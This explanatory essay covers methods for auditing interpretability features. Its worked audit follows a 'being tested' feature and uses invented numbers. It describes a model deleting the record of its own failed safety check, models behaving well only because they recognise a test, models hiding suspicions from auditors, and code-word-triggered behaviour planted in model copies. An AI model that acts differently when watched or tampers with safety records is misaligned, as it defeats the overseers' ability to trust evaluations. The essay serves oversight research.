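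If an SAE has split a concept over several features, suppressing one of them may change nothing. The result looks the same when a concept is readable but the model doesn't use it. The auditor should therefore start with the easier check, whether the suppressed feature was active at all, and then look for related features before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

A feature's precision also depends on the mix of passages it is used on. Suppose a feature is active on 50% of tests and 1% of everything else. In a collection where half the passages are tests, 98% of the passages it flags are tests. If the auditor uses the same feature on ordinary traffic, where one conversation in 1,000 is a test, only about 5% of the conversations it flags are tests.

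### Agreement across methods and difference across concepts

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. Two questionnaires might agree because they measure the same trait, or because people answer all questionnaires in a similar way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing the correlations.

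Convergent validity means that different methods agree when they measure the same trait. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. Campbell and Fiske required two measures of the same trait, made by different methods, to correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other traits, even measures made by the same method.

An auditor can apply this to features by treating concepts as the traits. Suppose the auditor records the activity of two features on a set of transcripts, then asks the model after each one whether it was a test and whether it was about AI safety. The invented correlations below are for the feature labelled "being tested":

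| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about being tested | 0.60 |
| The model's answers about AI safety | 0.55 |
| The feature labelled "AI safety" | 0.70 |

The feature fails the discriminant test, even though its agreement of 0.60 looks like good convergent validity. It agrees almost as closely with the answers about AI safety, and more closely with the AI safety feature.

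Some of that correlation could be real, because tests are often about AI safety. The auditor can remove it by using equal numbers of safety tests, other tests, ordinary conversations about safety and ordinary conversations about other things. The two concepts are then independent, so a feature for one should be nearly uncorrelated with the other. Sion uses a stricter version, with pairs of prompts in which the target changes while the choice and other specified inputs stay the same.

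Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have little in common. An SAE feature and a probe both read the model's activations, and if the auditor built them from the same passages, they may share mistakes. Asking the model is more independent, though a model that hides its suspicions could give false answers.

### A worked audit of "being tested"

The following numbers are also invented. In an audit, a model finds that its own code has failed a safety check and has the chance to delete the record. It does so in only 4 of 200 runs. A feature labelled "being tested" is active in many of the other runs, and the auditor wants to know whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

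The label score is 0.82 on average over five draws, and a random direction scores 0.66 on the same draws. With a standard deviation of 0.06, the difference of 0.16 is well above the 0.09 needed. The label therefore describes something real about the feature. The auditor then runs the model on 400 balanced passages, 100 of each kind:

| Kind of passage | Share on which the feature is active |
|---|---|
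| Tests about AI safety | 80% |
| Other tests | 30% |
| Ordinary conversations about AI safety | 25% |
| Other ordinary conversations | 1% |

The feature is active on 55% of tests and 13% of other passages, so it can help an auditor select transcripts to read, but a transcript may be a test even if the feature is inactive. The feature responds almost as strongly to topic as to whether a passage is a test, since the share of active passages is 42 percentage points higher for tests than for other passages and 37 points higher for AI safety than for other topics. "Tests about AI safety" would be a better label, though the feature is also active on 25% of ordinary conversations about safety.

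Next, the auditor checks that the feature is active in 200 new runs, then suppresses it. The model deletes the record in 6 runs, compared with 5 when the auditor suppresses a random feature instead. The change from the original 4 in 200 is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +4. Suppression therefore has no large effect, but it could have a small one.

The auditor planted concepts in ten copies of the model by training each copy to behave well only when a different code word was present. Suppressing the best-matching feature changed the behaviour of only four copies, so the intervention missed a real cause in the other six. This makes its failure on the "being tested" feature much weaker evidence that the model's good behaviour did not depend on recognising the test.

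### Estimating the probability of a motive

An auditor can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much conflicting scores weaken the case for a claim, such as the claim that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Suppose the auditor gives this claim a prior probability of 0.3, based on audits of similar models. The prior odds are then 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. For each result, the auditor multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

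Suppose the active feature, with its good label score, has a ratio of 3. A probe that also reads "being tested" has a ratio of 2. For the failed suppression, the auditor at first assumes that the result would occur 18% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false, which gives a ratio of 1/5:

odds = (0.3/0.7) × 3 × 2 × 1/5 = 0.51

probability = 0.51/1.51 = 0.34

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. If the auditor trained the probe on the passages used for the label score, the probe's result may add no new evidence. In that case its ratio is 1, and the probability falls to 0.20.

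The planted concepts matter more than this because they suggest that suppression fails 60% of the time even when the model uses the concept. That makes the ratio 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, instead of 1/5.

| Evidence from the failed suppression | Probe adds evidence | Probe adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1/5, as first assumed | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of 2/3, after the planted concepts | 0.63 | 0.46 |

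With the original ratio of 1/5, the evidence leaves the probability of the motive close to the prior or lowers it, but with 2/3, the evidence raises it. With only ten copies, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would put the ratio between about 0.3 and 1.

The ratio of 3 for the active feature is the hardest to justify. An auditor could estimate it from repeated runs of one prompt. Suppose the feature is active early in 75% of the runs where the model later writes that it suspects a test, and in 25% of the other runs. This gives a ratio of 3, and the difference can't come from the prompt, which is the same each time. But the ratio could be too low if the model suspected a test in some of the other runs without writing so, or too high because a model can recognise a test without acting on it. It is best to try several values and see whether the decision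 changes.

### How the cost of a mistake changes the decision

An auditor who accepts the model's good behaviour as genuine risks false reassurance. One who investigates further risks a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the good behaviour depended on recognising the test, *R* the cost of false reassurance and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Investigating is the better choice if

p × R > (1 − p) × A, or p > A/(A + R)

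If false reassurance is ten times as harmful as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. All four probabilities in the table are above it, so the auditor should investigate and doesn't need to resolve the conflict between the scores first. If false reassurance is three times as harmful, the threshold is 0.25. Only 0.20 is below it, so it is worth finding out whether the probe adds evidence and how often suppression misses a real cause. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5 and only 0.63 justifies an investigation.

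How much evidence an auditor needs also depends on the action they are considering. Reading 50 more transcripts takes little effort, so a modest probability of a problem is enough to justify it. Delaying a release is far more disruptive and should require stronger evidence, and publicly accusing a model of faking good behaviour should require even more.

With a cost ratio of three, the auditor in the example should suppress all the related features together, at every position where they are active, before accepting the test result. Until then, the auditor can treat the feature's activation as a useful sign of a test about AI safety, but its inactivity shows little, and its label needs rewriting. The scores do not establish why the model behaved well, so the 2% deletion rate may not apply when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

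### Requiring a causal test

An auditor could follow a simpler rule and reject any label that no intervention supports. The argument for this rule is strong, because only a change to the model can show that its behaviour depends on the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues, however, regard label scores and interventions as complementary, because label scores can cover millions of features while interventions connect a feature to behaviour.

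Strictly requiring causal evidence is a problem because interventions can mislead too, by missing redundant copies or by pushing activations outside their natural range. Sion therefore treats a successful intervention as evidence of a causal contribution only if it is selective. A strict requirement would also rule out monitors that work well without causal evidence, such as Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests. Requiring causal tests makes sense for claims about motive, but not for every use of a feature.

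### Judging tools by their results in audits

Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give less weight to scores for individual features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025), the team argues that researchers should measure progress with proxy tasks. These are concrete tasks that resemble the real goal, such as finding a hidden objective that other researchers trained into a model.

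The argument draws on the team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and learned little from designs that improved reconstruction, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable. It learned more by testing a prediction that probes built from a few SAE features would hold up better on new kinds of data, and found the prediction mostly false.

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The result was useful, but an auditor cannot tell from the 8% alone whether the steering revealed misbehaviour or caused some of it. That requires the same kinds of evidence as for judging a feature, such as a comparison with random directions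 and a measure of side effects.

The team itself warns about optimising too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that success on tasks tends to replace understanding as the goal. It points to natural language autoencoders, whose users can't trace which part of an activation produced a description and may receive a false account of what the model is thinking.

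Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks, partly because knowing the mechanism helps when external evidence can't distinguish between hypotheses. Auditors face this problem because an honest model and a model that suspects a test can produce the same transcript. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle view. It credits the pragmatic approach with grounding research in actual behaviour but finds something missing in both approaches.

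Task results can't stand in for feature scores, because a tool that succeeds in 80% of audits can still be wrong about a particular feature. However, an auditor needs the tool's record on cases with known answers to estimate likelihood ratios, so audit tasks can support the procedure but not replace it.

### Combining the scores into one number

Developers who have to choose among dozens of SAEs would like a single number. It makes comparison easy, averages out some noise, and stops people from reporting only their best score. In CE-Bench, Gulko and colleagues combine three quantities:

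score = contrast + independence − 0.25 × sparsity

Contrast is the largest difference in any feature's activity between two stories about the same subject. Independence is the largest difference between any feature's activity and its usual activity. The sparsity term is a penalty.

Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it made the combined score agree best with the label scores in SAEBench. The rank correlation with those scores was 0.55 without the sparsity term, 0.68 with a weight of 1, and 0.71 with a weight of 0.25. They measured this agreement on the same 48 SAEs that they used to choose the weight, so the 0.71 is probably a little too high. More importantly, the best weight depends on what the combined score is supposed to match. Tuning it to match steering results might produce a different weight and a different ranking.

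A combined score also hides which metrics were high and which were low. A feature with a precision of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 has the same average as one with a precision of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.9, but an auditor would trust the first when it is active and the second when it is inactive. The Bayesian calculation also produces one number, but that number is the probability of one stated claim, and anyone can see how each piece of evidence contributed to it.

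### Studying the network's own neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, questions whether auditors need SAEs at all. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. The best-known case was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that was active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

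Cammarata also retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are now easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project, which he started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

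He explains most of the remaining mixtures as growth from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, some features that seem to mix concepts developed from one related meaning to the next, and the passages that activate them don't show that history.

A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. It uses random directions as baselines and tests each description in several ways, including detection and simulation.

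The same news report, which draws on *MIT Technology Review*, describes two critical replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) summarises Nanda's objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

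Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may not contradict each other, because someone could know the main function of most neurons and still not know how they work together. Cammarata cautions that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as one function. He advises against optimising a single "cleanliness" score.

Using neurons would solve one problem for auditors, because a neuron is part of the model and can't disappear when someone trains a second SAE from a different random start. But a neuron labelled "being tested" would still need the same checks for false alarms, missed cases and side effects, because the label could be wrong. In one of Cammarata's own examples, his tool reported unrelated functions for a neuron that detects the *Titanic*, but many of these turned out to be places where the next word was "boat". The tool had used only the preceding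 text, so it missed what the neuron was predicting.
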